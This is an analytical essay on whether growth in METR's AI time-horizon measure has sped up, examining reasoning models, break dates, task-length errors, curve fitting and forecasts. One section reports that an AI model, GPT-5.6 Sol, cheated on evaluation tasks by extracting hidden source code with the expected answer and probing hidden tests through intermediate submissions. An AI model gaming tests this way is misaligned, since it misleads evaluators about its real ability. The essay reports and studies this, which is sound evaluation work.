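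A commenter on a forecast of AI timelines argued that the methods behind recent progress are very expensive to scale, but that the first increases cost little because laboratories began from such a low level. Suppose pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. If each tenfold increase lengthens horizons by a similar amount, progress is fast while reinforcement learning is a small part of the total cost and slows once it makes up most of it.

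The commenter relied on an October 2025 estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling. Ord estimated that laboratories had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Scaling it up by another factor of a million would multiply the total cost by a million. The commenter named two other gains that may not repeat: training data written by paid experts, and more computing power used while a model answers.

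People who think reasoning models gave a one-off boost disagree about its size. One commenter estimated in 2025 that if the effect of reinforcement learning stopped soon, it would have moved the old trend forward by less than a year, or at most 1.7 doublings. Another forum writer considered two years of 3.5-month doublings followed by a return to seven months. That would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implies, a lead of two years.

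The TH1 data are closer to the smaller figure. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.8 doublings above the line fitted to the five record-setting models from before 2024, a lead of about 13 months at the old pace. Five models are a weak basis for such a long extrapolation, and the standard error of the gap is about 0.8 doublings.

### Arguments for a lasting change

Kwa and colleagues thought a one-time boost was the less likely outcome. They expected training for agency to raise the growth rate above the 2019–2024 trend, because research on it is likely to continue and it may lengthen horizons using less computing power than pretraining.

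The slope among reasoning models is the main statistical evidence on this side. A pure jump predicts that reasoning models improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, whereas Epoch AI found that their trend was about two to three times as steep. The TH1 record-setters show a somewhat smaller difference:

| | Non-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | 8 | 6 |
| Slope (doublings a year) | 1.66 | 3.06 |
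| Doubling time | 220 days | 119 days |

At the release of o1-preview, the reasoning line is 0.14 doublings above the other line, with a standard error of 0.38. Nearly all of the difference between the lines is therefore in the slope, although a jump of almost a full doubling remains possible.

This is good evidence against a sudden jump but much weaker evidence against a temporary boost, because the six reasoning models span only 14 months, during which laboratories were scaling up reinforcement learning from a low level. A temporary boost and a lasting change of rate would both produce a steep line over that period. They differ in whether the line stays steep once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training costs.

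Part of the temporary account is easier to test. If horizons grew longer mainly because models used more computing power on each answer, older models should have been able to match newer ones by using more too. Kwa and colleagues found that most models' success rates stopped rising well before the models reached the token limit, the cap on how much text a model may process and produce. One of the forecasters replying to the commenter made the same point with a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which GPT-4o levelled off at a horizon of roughly ten minutes while GPT-5 went past two hours. More computing power could not have closed that gap for GPT-4o, so GPT-5 must be better in some other way. That improvement could still have come from a kind of training that will soon become expensive.

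Another participant objected that pretraining had only paused. Companies were building much larger data centres, and this participant expected pretraining to regain importance as those centres opened. Growth from one source might then take over as growth from the other slowed.

The forecaster had already allowed for the speed-up being partly temporary by putting the present doubling time at 5.5 months, a slower pace than the recent trend. This is 2.2 doublings a year, a little over a third of the way from the seven-month rate to the four-month rate. Such a compromise is reasonable when the data cannot settle how much of the speed-up will last, but the exact figure is a judgement.

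### Several jumps in succession

A jump may be followed by others. If horizons grow at the old rate and also double suddenly once a year, they gain 2.71 doublings a year on average, or one every 4.4 months. Over many years, this staircase has the same slope as a steady trend at that average rate and differs only in its scatter. Models spread evenly along steps of height $d$ doublings have a standard deviation of $d/\sqrt{12}$ around the average line, or 0.29 doublings if each step is a twofold increase.

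The record-setting models since 2024 have a total scatter of only 0.21 doublings, including measurement error, so regular twofold jumps are unlikely. Steps of half a doubling every six months would contribute a scatter of 0.14 and could easily go unnoticed.

The older part of the series may also contain a large step. On TH1, the horizon rose ninefold in the year from GPT-3.5 to the first GPT-4, then stayed flat until GPT-4o. The seven-month trend may therefore be an average of bursts and pauses, in which case the speed-up since 2024 could be another burst.

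Ge and colleagues built this idea into a formal model. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and a factor for reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\,B(t)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,R(t)\big).$$

Here $B$ and $R$ are S-curves that rise from 0 to 1, and $R$ applies only to models trained to reason. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which the reasoning term climbs from zero and levels off at $\log_2(1+\gamma_2)$ doublings, so it acts as a jump spread over several years. As base ability levels off, reasoning can keep the total rising, and the series may look like uninterrupted exponential growth.

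Their fit puts the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model fits better than METR's exponential, but they do not claim the comparison is fair, because the model has more parameters and they judged it on the same horizons they fitted it to. Its projections stay close to METR's until about July 2026, so horizons measured up to the end of 2025 could not show which was right.

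The paper's theorem models successive breakthroughs as a product of a fixed number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, but its growth rate falls steadily between the first and last inflection points, and after the last one the product levels off. A fixed number of breakthroughs therefore leads to a slowdown, and steady growth requires new ones to keep arriving. Ge and colleagues interpret METR's extrapolation as assuming that they will. They note that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade but that nothing guarantees more.

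*TasteVal* (2026) finds a later break in a different measure. It compares the experimental research taste of AI systems with that of human experts and expresses the result as a compute multiplier. It fits a trend to models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, each at the frontier when tested against its contemporaries, and finds that the trend changed in December 2025. The multiplier's relation to the Epoch Capabilities Index also changed, at GPT-5.2, so a faster rise in general capability would not by itself explain the break.

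*TasteVal* chooses the break date again in each of 1,000 bootstrap rounds, so its intervals for the doubling times include uncertainty about the date, which many trend fits leave out. Research taste is a different ability from completing software tasks, so this break is not evidence of a second speed-up in time horizons. But it shows why a model with exactly one change may be too simple for AI progress.

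A longer series can make a jump much easier to identify. One forum commenter applied a supremum test to 58 records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The test detected a sudden drop in training time in November 2024, when contestants adopted a faster method called FlexAttention. Forty-six of the records came after the drop, so the commenter could compare the level and the trend before and after it. METR's series had only seven record-setting models from o1-preview to the end of 2025.

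### Whether the dates fit

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, it should not have begun before they existed. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, but the two forum analyses and the fourteen-model fit all put the break between March and May. One of the forum analyses notes this mismatch and adds that several models without a built-in chain of thought already lay on the faster trend.

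The break date is too uncertain for this objection to be decisive. The rough 95% range found earlier includes the release of o1-preview. Epoch AI dates the change in METR's series to a month after that release, but dates the change in its own capabilities index to April 2024. If both breaks have one cause, at least one of those dates is several months off.

Joined lines can also date a change too early. If a jump and a steeper slope arrive together at $\tau$, the new line extended backwards meets the old one where $d+c(t-\tau)=0$, that is, at

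$$t=\tau-\frac dc.$$

A fit that forces the lines to meet tends to put the break near this earlier point. Suppose the doubling time fell from seven months to four when o1-preview was released, and horizons also jumped by 0.43 doublings, or about a third. The lines would meet four months earlier, in mid-May 2024. A real change in September could therefore produce the spring dates. In the TH1 data, the measured jump is smaller, and the lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models meet in early August.

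The non-reasoning models on the faster trend are weaker evidence than they seem. Extended backwards, the line through the six reasoning record-setters passes within 0.03 doublings of the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.4 below the June version. But the line through the models from before 2024 passes only 0.3 doublings below the October version and 0.2 below the June one. The two lines cross in the summer of 2024 and stay within 0.3 doublings of each other from June to October. That gap is about the size of the measurement error, so a model released in those months can lie on both lines. Differences in this range are also hard to interpret, since Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI.

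Others accept the early date but suggest that laboratories began large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers before they released models with visible reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering for its time, which led some observers to suspect such training, and researchers published GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, in 2024. An earlier start to this training would explain why the speed-up seems to begin in spring and why Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept pace with o1-preview.

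The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the break is circumstantial, because outsiders do not know when each laboratory adopted it or on what scale. This also makes the explanation hard to refute. If adoption could have begun any time from 2023 to late 2024, almost any fitted break date would be consistent with it.

Sorting models by type removes the need to choose a break date. The forum analyst fitted one line to models with a built-in chain of thought and another to models without one, this time including models that had not set a record. The analyst considered the result good evidence that chain-of-thought reasoning was responsible, but acknowledged that laboratories might have expanded reinforcement learning at the same time.

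Once reasoning models took the lead, laboratories had less reason to build their strongest models without reasoning. Later non-reasoning models may therefore be smaller or cheaper products, and including them would flatten the non-reasoning trend line even if the underlying technology had kept improving. Because release date, training method and commercial purpose all changed together, fitting a separate line to each type of model cannot show which of these factors caused the difference, and more data of the same kind would not solve the problem.

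## Changes in the measure that can look like acceleration

The tests so far depend on the horizon being a noisy but fair measure of ability, but its scale may be uneven. If one doubling of task length makes tasks much harder for AI and the next makes them barely harder, the horizon will grow slowly and then fast even if ability improves steadily.

Let $f(x)$ be the difficulty for AI of tasks whose log2 length is $x$. A model succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty matches its ability $\theta$, so its log2 horizon $y$ satisfies $f(y)=\theta$. If ability rises by $r$ units a year, the slope of the horizon is

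$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{r}{f'(y)}.$$

Suppose each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only a quarter of a unit. Ability rises steadily by 1.71 units a year, which gives a doubling time of seven months on most of the scale. Between 2 and 30 minutes the doubling time drops to 1.75 months, so the horizon crosses that range in 7 months instead of 27. Above 30 minutes, the doubling time returns to seven months. An uneven patch in the scale therefore looks like a jump, in this case of 2.9 doublings. The scale would imitate a lasting increase in the growth rate only if each doubling added less difficulty at every length above some point.

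Kwa and colleagues encountered a stretched scale when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from large open-source software projects. The doubling time for 2024 models was around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks.

The way task lengths were estimated may explain the difference. SWE-bench's annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors had not spent that time and took longer than the estimates, which fell furthest short on the easiest issues.

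For example, suppose a weak model can handle tasks that take a contractor 16 minutes, and ten months later a stronger model can handle tasks that take 64 minutes. The horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is five months. If the annotators estimated the 16-minute tasks at 4 minutes but got the 64-minute tasks right, the horizon appears to rise from 4 minutes to 64, and the doubling time appears to be two and a half months. If they had estimated every task at a quarter of its length, the measured doubling time would still be five months.

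To account for the whole gap between 143 and 70 days, the distortion would have to change by a factor of about six over a year of progress. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on issues from METR's own code, so differences of that size do occur. But Kwa and colleagues present the underestimated times only as a likely contributor and don't show that they explain the whole gap.

METR's scale has a join at about one minute, where success rates change abruptly between the single-action tasks and the longer ones. As a check, Kwa and colleagues dropped the short tasks and refitted the trend for 2023–2025. In the first version of their paper, the resulting growth rate was within 11% of the long-run rate. In the current version, it is about 20% higher, or one doubling every 172 days. The long-run rate therefore doesn't depend heavily on the join, although this comparison also includes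 any real change of pace after 2023.

### The same models on two task suites

METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1 was close to a natural experiment, because the measure changed while the models stayed the same. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, including 26 that received a new human completion time. Only 102 of the 228 tasks now in the suite are unchanged. Most of the removals and revisions addressed confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes models could exploit.

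METR re-ran only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1, so it fitted the two trends to partly different sets of models. This turns out to matter very little. Seven record-setters since 2023 have a published horizon on both suites, and a line through those seven gives 165 days on TH1 and 131 on TH1.1, just as METR found. The new horizons of these seven models are therefore enough to produce the whole change:

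| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change (doublings) | Share of the increase in slope since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 | 29% |
| GPT-4 (November version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5 | −0.88 | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.10 | 1% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 | 5% |

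The two GPT-4 versions contribute 62% of the increase, because their horizons fell sharply and they come at the start of the window. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, about as many doublings as the March version of GPT-4 lost, but GPT-5 has about half the effect because it is closer to the middle of the window.

The GPT-4 versions can't explain the shorter doubling time since 2024, because OpenAI released both in 2023. The doubling time from a line through the last five models in the table falls from 113 days to 90, and GPT-4o's lower horizon accounts for 72% of the increase in slope.

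GPT-4o's horizon fell partly because METR switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Either the new tasks or the new software alone cuts the horizon to about 6 minutes, and both together cut it to 5. METR found that the software had a small effect overall, but GPT-4o did significantly better under Vivaria. The measured pace since 2024 therefore depends partly on how well GPT-4o worked with a particular scaffold.

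The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, partly because both versions of the long trend use the same TH1 horizons for models before 2023. The models that METR re-ran fall in the middle and at the end of the series, where the lower horizons for 2023–2024 largely offset the higher ones for 2025. Together, the changes in the table add only 0.03 doublings a year to the long-run slope.

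The slope since 2024 exceeds the long-run slope by 1.5 doublings a year on TH1 and by 2.3 on TH1.1. About a third of the apparent acceleration on TH1.1 therefore depends on the change of measure.

That third may not be an error. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but it considers TH1.1 the better suite. If TH1.1 is better, TH1 understated the acceleration. The bend also appears without the revision, since the fourteen-model fits that favoured a break used only TH1 horizons.

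TH1.1's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 lies within TH1's 95% interval. METR cautions that this is not very reassuring, because the interval applies to an entirely new set of tasks, and two-thirds of TH1.1's tasks come from TH1.

### Tasks that nobody timed

Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that are eight hours or longer, only 5 have measured human times, compared with 6 of 14 in TH1. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, warned in a METR publication that a systematic error in the lengths of the long tasks could distort the acceleration measured in 2025.

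If METR's task lengths were right for tasks of a few minutes but twice the true length for tasks of several hours, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 160 minutes instead of 320. The long-run trend would hardly change, but the doubling time since GPT-4o would rise from 93 days to 112.

The error would have to be much larger to explain the whole speed-up. If the record had doubled every seven months from GPT-4o's 5 minutes, it would have reached about 31 minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The measured value is ten times that. On TH1, where GPT-4o starts higher, the measured value is five times the projected one.

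An error that large across all the long tasks seems unlikely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares estimates with measured times for tasks that have both and concludes that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Errors in individual estimates partly cancel, so the average error should be smaller. Still, tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions may be harder to estimate than those in the comparison.

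Random errors in task lengths can also bias the top of the scale. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths tend to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the scale. To gauge the effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes.

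METR roughly estimates a 30% reduction for frontier models, but can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so it raises only the end of the series, which makes recent growth look faster.

### The corrected curve fit

The correction of 3 March 2026 dealt with the penalty term that had made METR's fitted curves too shallow. Instead of simply choosing the horizon $h$ and steepness $\beta$ that made a model's results most likely, METR's code maximised

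$$C\cdot\log L(h,\beta)-\beta^2, \qquad C=10,$$

where $\log L$ is the weighted log-likelihood and the second term penalises steep curves.

A shallower curve lengthens a strong model's estimated horizon and shortens a weak model's. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so its many successes on them determine the left side of its curve. A shallower curve through those successes reaches 50% at a longer task length. A weak model's curve depends mostly on tasks longer than its horizon, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. METR fixed the problem by raising $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

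The correction lowered the horizons of recent models and tended to raise those of weak models, so it should lengthen the doubling time. METR's note gives no corrected doubling time, but we can roughly estimate the effect from GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. The table keeps GPT-4o at 5 minutes and applies the largest reductions that METR considers for recent models, one at a time.

| Assumption about Claude Opus 4.5 | Horizon (minutes) | Doubling time since GPT-4o |
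|---|---|---|
| TH1.1 value of January 2026 | 320 | 93 days |
| 20% lower, for the corrected curve fit | 256 | 99 days |
| 35% lower, for a different type of curve | 208 | 104 days |
| 60% lower, for errors in task lengths | 128 | 120 days |
| Seven-month doubling since GPT-4o | 31 | 213 days |

By this estimate, the March correction adds about six days. Even the 60% reduction leaves a doubling time of about four months.

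The 35% reduction comes from METR's trials of eleven other ways to fit the success rates. Under the usual logistic curve, a strong model's failure on a very easy task is almost impossible, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

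The fast recent pace doesn't depend on the logistic curve. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, an independent reanalysis of 18 frontier models, uses a curve constrained only to fall as tasks get longer. It gives doubling times of 111 to 121 days for the 80% horizon and about 130 days for a measure based on the whole curve.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. Their Model 1 gives AI model $j$ a success probability $p$ on tasks of length $t$:

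$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t).$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the AI model's ability, and $f$ is a flexible curve that can rise unevenly but never falls. All the AI models share $f$ and $\beta$. If $f$ is a straight line, the formula reduces to METR's logistic curve with a common steepness, which Nguyen and Fithian used as their baseline.

Their Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the value that $f$ predicts from the task's length. Tasks in the same family share part of this scatter. The model lets repeated attempts at a task be correlated, which the data strongly support: 83% of the sets of repeated attempts are all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

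Nguyen and Fithian tested both models on task families left out of the fit. Both had better average scores than the baseline on all twelve accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the scale but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes only a small gain in ability, while the next tenfold rise, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes a much larger gain because difficulty increases with length again.

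Record-setting models crossed the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, so it could explain the bend. Nguyen and Fithian don't test this, but one of their other results counts against it. When they rescaled Model 2's ability scores to match METR's log horizons as closely as possible, the match had an R² of 0.996, visibly closer than the match between METR's horizons and Model 2's own horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian think this happens because METR's fit uses results on tasks of every length, so a local flat stretch has little effect on it. METR's published horizons are therefore nearly an ability score labelled in minutes. They argue that if $f$ is uneven, such a score is still useful but should not be called a time horizon.

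The flat stretch can therefore explain little of the bend in METR's series, though Nguyen and Fithian don't draw this conclusion. If ability had risen steadily, METR's horizons would match ability no better than they match a straight line over time. The straight line has an R² of 0.972 for the fourteen record-setters, compared with 0.996 for ability. This comparison is only approximate, because Nguyen and Fithian used a different set of models, but it suggests that ability bent upwards too.

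The timing also fits poorly. A flat stretch should produce a burst of growth that ends at about 30 minutes. On TH1, the record rose by only 0.8 doublings in the 14 months from the first GPT-4 to GPT-4o, both of which lie inside the stretch. Growth then stayed fast after the record had passed 30 minutes:

| Part of the series (TH1) | Range of horizons | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 | 2.4 to 36 seconds | 288 days |
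| o1 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 to 289 minutes | 118 days |

Neither row includes any of the flat stretch, yet the later pace is more than twice the earlier one. This comparison uses only eight models and assumes that doubling task length adds about as much difficulty above 30 minutes as below two minutes. If it adds less above 30 minutes, the scale could still account for part of the change.

Replacing horizons with ability scores doesn't give an absolute rate of progress either. Ability scores are measured in log-odds of success, and the same series could look straighter or more curved in a different unit, so any acceleration depends on the scale used. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks longer than the present ones may contain new flat or steep stretches. If METR's future horizons followed such a stretch, steady progress could look like another speed-up or a slowdown.

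### Few tasks between one and four hours

During 2025, the TH1 record rose from about 40 minutes to almost five hours. One forum critic counted only 14 TH1 tasks between one and four hours long. That is seven tasks per doubling of task length, so solving one more can lengthen a model's horizon by roughly 10%.

Having few tasks makes horizons noisier, but it doesn't by itself make the trend steeper. The critic's more serious objection is that training on similar tasks could make models' horizons grow faster than their general ability at software work. Most of these tasks come from HCAST, and the paper that introduced it describes each one. Many in this range are cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning problems, and a laboratory could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without thinking of METR.

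Other forum users replied that the evidence for exponential growth includes six years of earlier data and similar trends on other benchmarks. This defends the seven-month trend well but the acceleration less well, because the evidence for acceleration depends much more on the models of 2025.

Some evidence of a faster pace comes from before the record reached this range. The TH1 horizon rose from 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o to 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every 110 days. Kwa and colleagues also found that models had improved about as fast on the messier tasks in their suite as on the cleaner ones. If training on neat, automatically graded problems had produced most of the gains, progress on the messier tasks should have been slower.

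METR tested whether tasks with public solutions inflate the horizons. Solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. When METR recalculated the horizons without these 34 tasks, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it had done so well on RE-Bench. It succeeded on every attempt at one RE-Bench problem that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR thinks the model is simply good at optimisation problems.

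Claude Opus 4.6 came out after the fourteen record-setting models, so leaked solutions are unlikely to have caused the bend in their time horizons. But training on similar problems would also improve results on the private tasks, so removing the public tasks cannot reveal it.

### Scoring runs in which a model cheats

A model can also pass a task by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids, both of which METR counts as cheating. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

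GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a year and a half of progress. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement, and the two higher ones are far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably.

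All three ways of handling cheating runs can mislead. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it did not show. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several long tasks that matter most for a model at this level.

The choice of rule also determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol belongs in the frontier series. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours, the result under METR's standard rule, is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The model therefore set no record under that rule, and a frontier trend would leave it out. At 71 or 270 hours, it would have set a record by a wide margin and made the recent trend much steeper.

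For earlier models, the effect on the trend depends on how often they cheated and how much of it METR caught. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. If cheating became more common in 2024 and 2025, undetected cheating would have exaggerated the acceleration. But scoring detected cheating as failure would have hidden some real progress whenever a model could have solved the task honestly. Estimating the net effect would require cheating rates for successive record-setting models. These would have to be measured under the same prompts, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

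## Later models and other capability series as tests

METR first reported a possible speed-up in March 2025, when the newest model in its series was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every refit since then still includes the six record-setting models, from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that suggested the speed-up. If GPT-4o scored low or Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored high by chance, the same error affects the refit. Results from models released after March 2025 did not contribute to the original claim. METR had also published both growth rates by then, so an analyst can compare their forecasts with the later results without searching for a break date.

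Testing forecasts against later models takes time. Forecasts with doubling times of seven and four months diverge by 1.29 doublings a year. Over the 73 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, they diverge by only about a quarter of a doubling, which is no more than the error in measuring a single model.

### Forecasts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The simplest version of the test starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's TH1.1 horizon of 60 minutes and extends it at each rate. The slow forecast uses the 207-day doubling time from the current version of METR's paper. Most of the measured values come from METR's January 2026 release. The newsletter Understanding AI describes Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon as twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, the record-holder from December 2025.

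| Later record-setter | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast, 207-day doubling | Forecast, four-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 71 min | 80 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 min | 153 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 min | 284 min | 320 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 290 | 158 min | 313 min | about 360 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 191 min | 430 min | 719 min |

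All five models exceed both forecasts, but the four-month forecast is much closer, with a root-mean-square error of 0.5 doublings compared with 1.3 for the slow one. METR's curve-fit correction of March 2026 lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 to 293 minutes, which is still almost twice the slow forecast.

The slow forecast lies below every available interval, although the intervals are wide. The lower limits are 74 minutes for o3, 117 minutes for GPT-5 and 170 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, Understanding AI gives a range of 5 to 66 hours, the bottom of which is more than an hour and a half above the forecast.

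The weak point of the slow forecast is its starting value, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizon has an interval from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106, the forecast gives 184 minutes for GPT-5, 265 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 338 for Claude Opus 4.6, all inside the measured intervals. Starting from the top of the interval is a generous allowance, since most of the interval comes from shared task error, which would affect the later models too. The slow forecast would match the measured values exactly only with a starting horizon of about 125 minutes for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 226 for Claude Opus 4.6.

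A one-time jump, with no change in doubling time, would also pass the test. On TH1.1, the slow forecast is too low by 1.04 doublings for GPT-5 and by 1.10 for Claude Opus 4.5. A gain of one doubling soon after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed by growth at the old rate, would account for both. Only the shortfall for Claude Opus 4.6, at 1.9 doublings, is clearly too large for such a jump to explain.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes on TH1, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 70 minutes on TH1.1. The slow rate predicts 48 minutes and the four-month rate predicts 108. The measured value is about midway between them and implies a doubling time of 156 days. The change of suite makes this comparison less reliable. Still, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon has risen from about 4 to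 about 10, so some of the rapid growth at 50% reflects scattered successes on long tasks rather than dependable performance. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) also places Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above trend at 50%, though within the intervals, and about on trend at 80%.

### Forecasts from the trend lines of March 2025

A fitted line depends less on whether any single starting model happened to score high or low. It also makes sense to run this version on TH1, the suite METR used when it made the claim, so that the later revision of the tasks can't affect the result.

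A line fitted to the eleven record-setting models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a doubling time of 213 days, compared with the 212 METR published. A line fitted to the six from GPT-4o onward gives 122 days. METR's figure for 2024 models was 104 days, and the table includes a line with that doubling time through the average date and level of the same six models.

| Model | Long-run line (213 days) | Recent line (122 days) | Recent line (104 days) | Measured on TH1 |
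|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47 min | 77 min | 94 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 68 min | 147 min | 200 min | 138 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 min | 272 min | 413 min | 289 min |

The 122-day line comes within 0.3 doublings of every result. The 104-day line matches o3 but then overshoots two later results by half a doubling each. We would expect this if choosing a low starting point had made the first estimate of the faster pace too steep.

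The long-run line is too low by 1.2 doublings on average. Given the scatter of the eleven models and the uncertainty of the extrapolation, that average has a standard error of 0.37. A miss of 3.2 standard errors should occur about one time in a hundred if the line is right and models scatter around it independently. This probability needs no correction for a search over break dates, since nobody chose a break date.

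This result, like the break test, is weaker if the trend wanders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already half a doubling above the long-run line, and growth in a random walk continues from the latest level. The TH1 horizon rose by 2.37 doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 1.28 at the old rate. With the amount of wander estimated earlier for this series, the excess is 1.3 to 1.8 standard errors. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 would raise it to between two and three standard errors if METR had measured that model as precisely as the others, but its range of 5 to 66 hours is too wide for that.

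Checking forecasts only on the days when records fall slightly favours the fast rate, because the longest measured horizon stays flat between records while the forecasts keep rising. Just before GPT-5's release, o3 had the longest TH1.1 horizon in the table, at 121 minutes, which was closer to the slow forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (104) than to the fast one (152). Just before Claude Opus 4.5, the longest was GPT-5's 214 minutes, about halfway between the slow forecast (149) and the fast one (283). Just before Claude Opus 4.6, it was about 360 minutes, much closer to the fast forecast (428) than to the slow one (190). So even on the dates least favourable to the fast rate, the record rose further and further above the slow forecast.

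The forum post that described METR's January 2026 release as confirmation of the speed-up was partly right. Its author had considered the faster trend speculative while it rested on six data points. Adding the 2025 models on TH1 could easily have lengthened the doubling time since 2024, but it stayed close to the original 104 days, at 109. The further drop to 89 days came from new tasks and re-measured horizons, so it is not evidence about later models. The author's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the first record of 2026 suggested faster growth instead.

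### The ceiling of the task suite

The test ends in the spring of 2026 because METR had too few long tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, and only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. At this level the 50% point depends on a few tasks, most of which have estimated human times, and one more or one fewer success can move it by hours.

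Claude Mythos Preview's lower bound of 16 hours is still informative. For April 2026, the slow forecast from Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 4 hours and the four-month forecast is about 10, so this is another result above both. A doubling time of 89 days would give about 24 hours, which the bound neither supports nor excludes. Statisticians call such a value censored. Treating it as exactly 16 hours would make the doubling time since Claude Opus 4.6 appear to be about 146 days, the slowest pace compatible with the two figures, and the apparent slowdown would be caused by the measurement ceiling.

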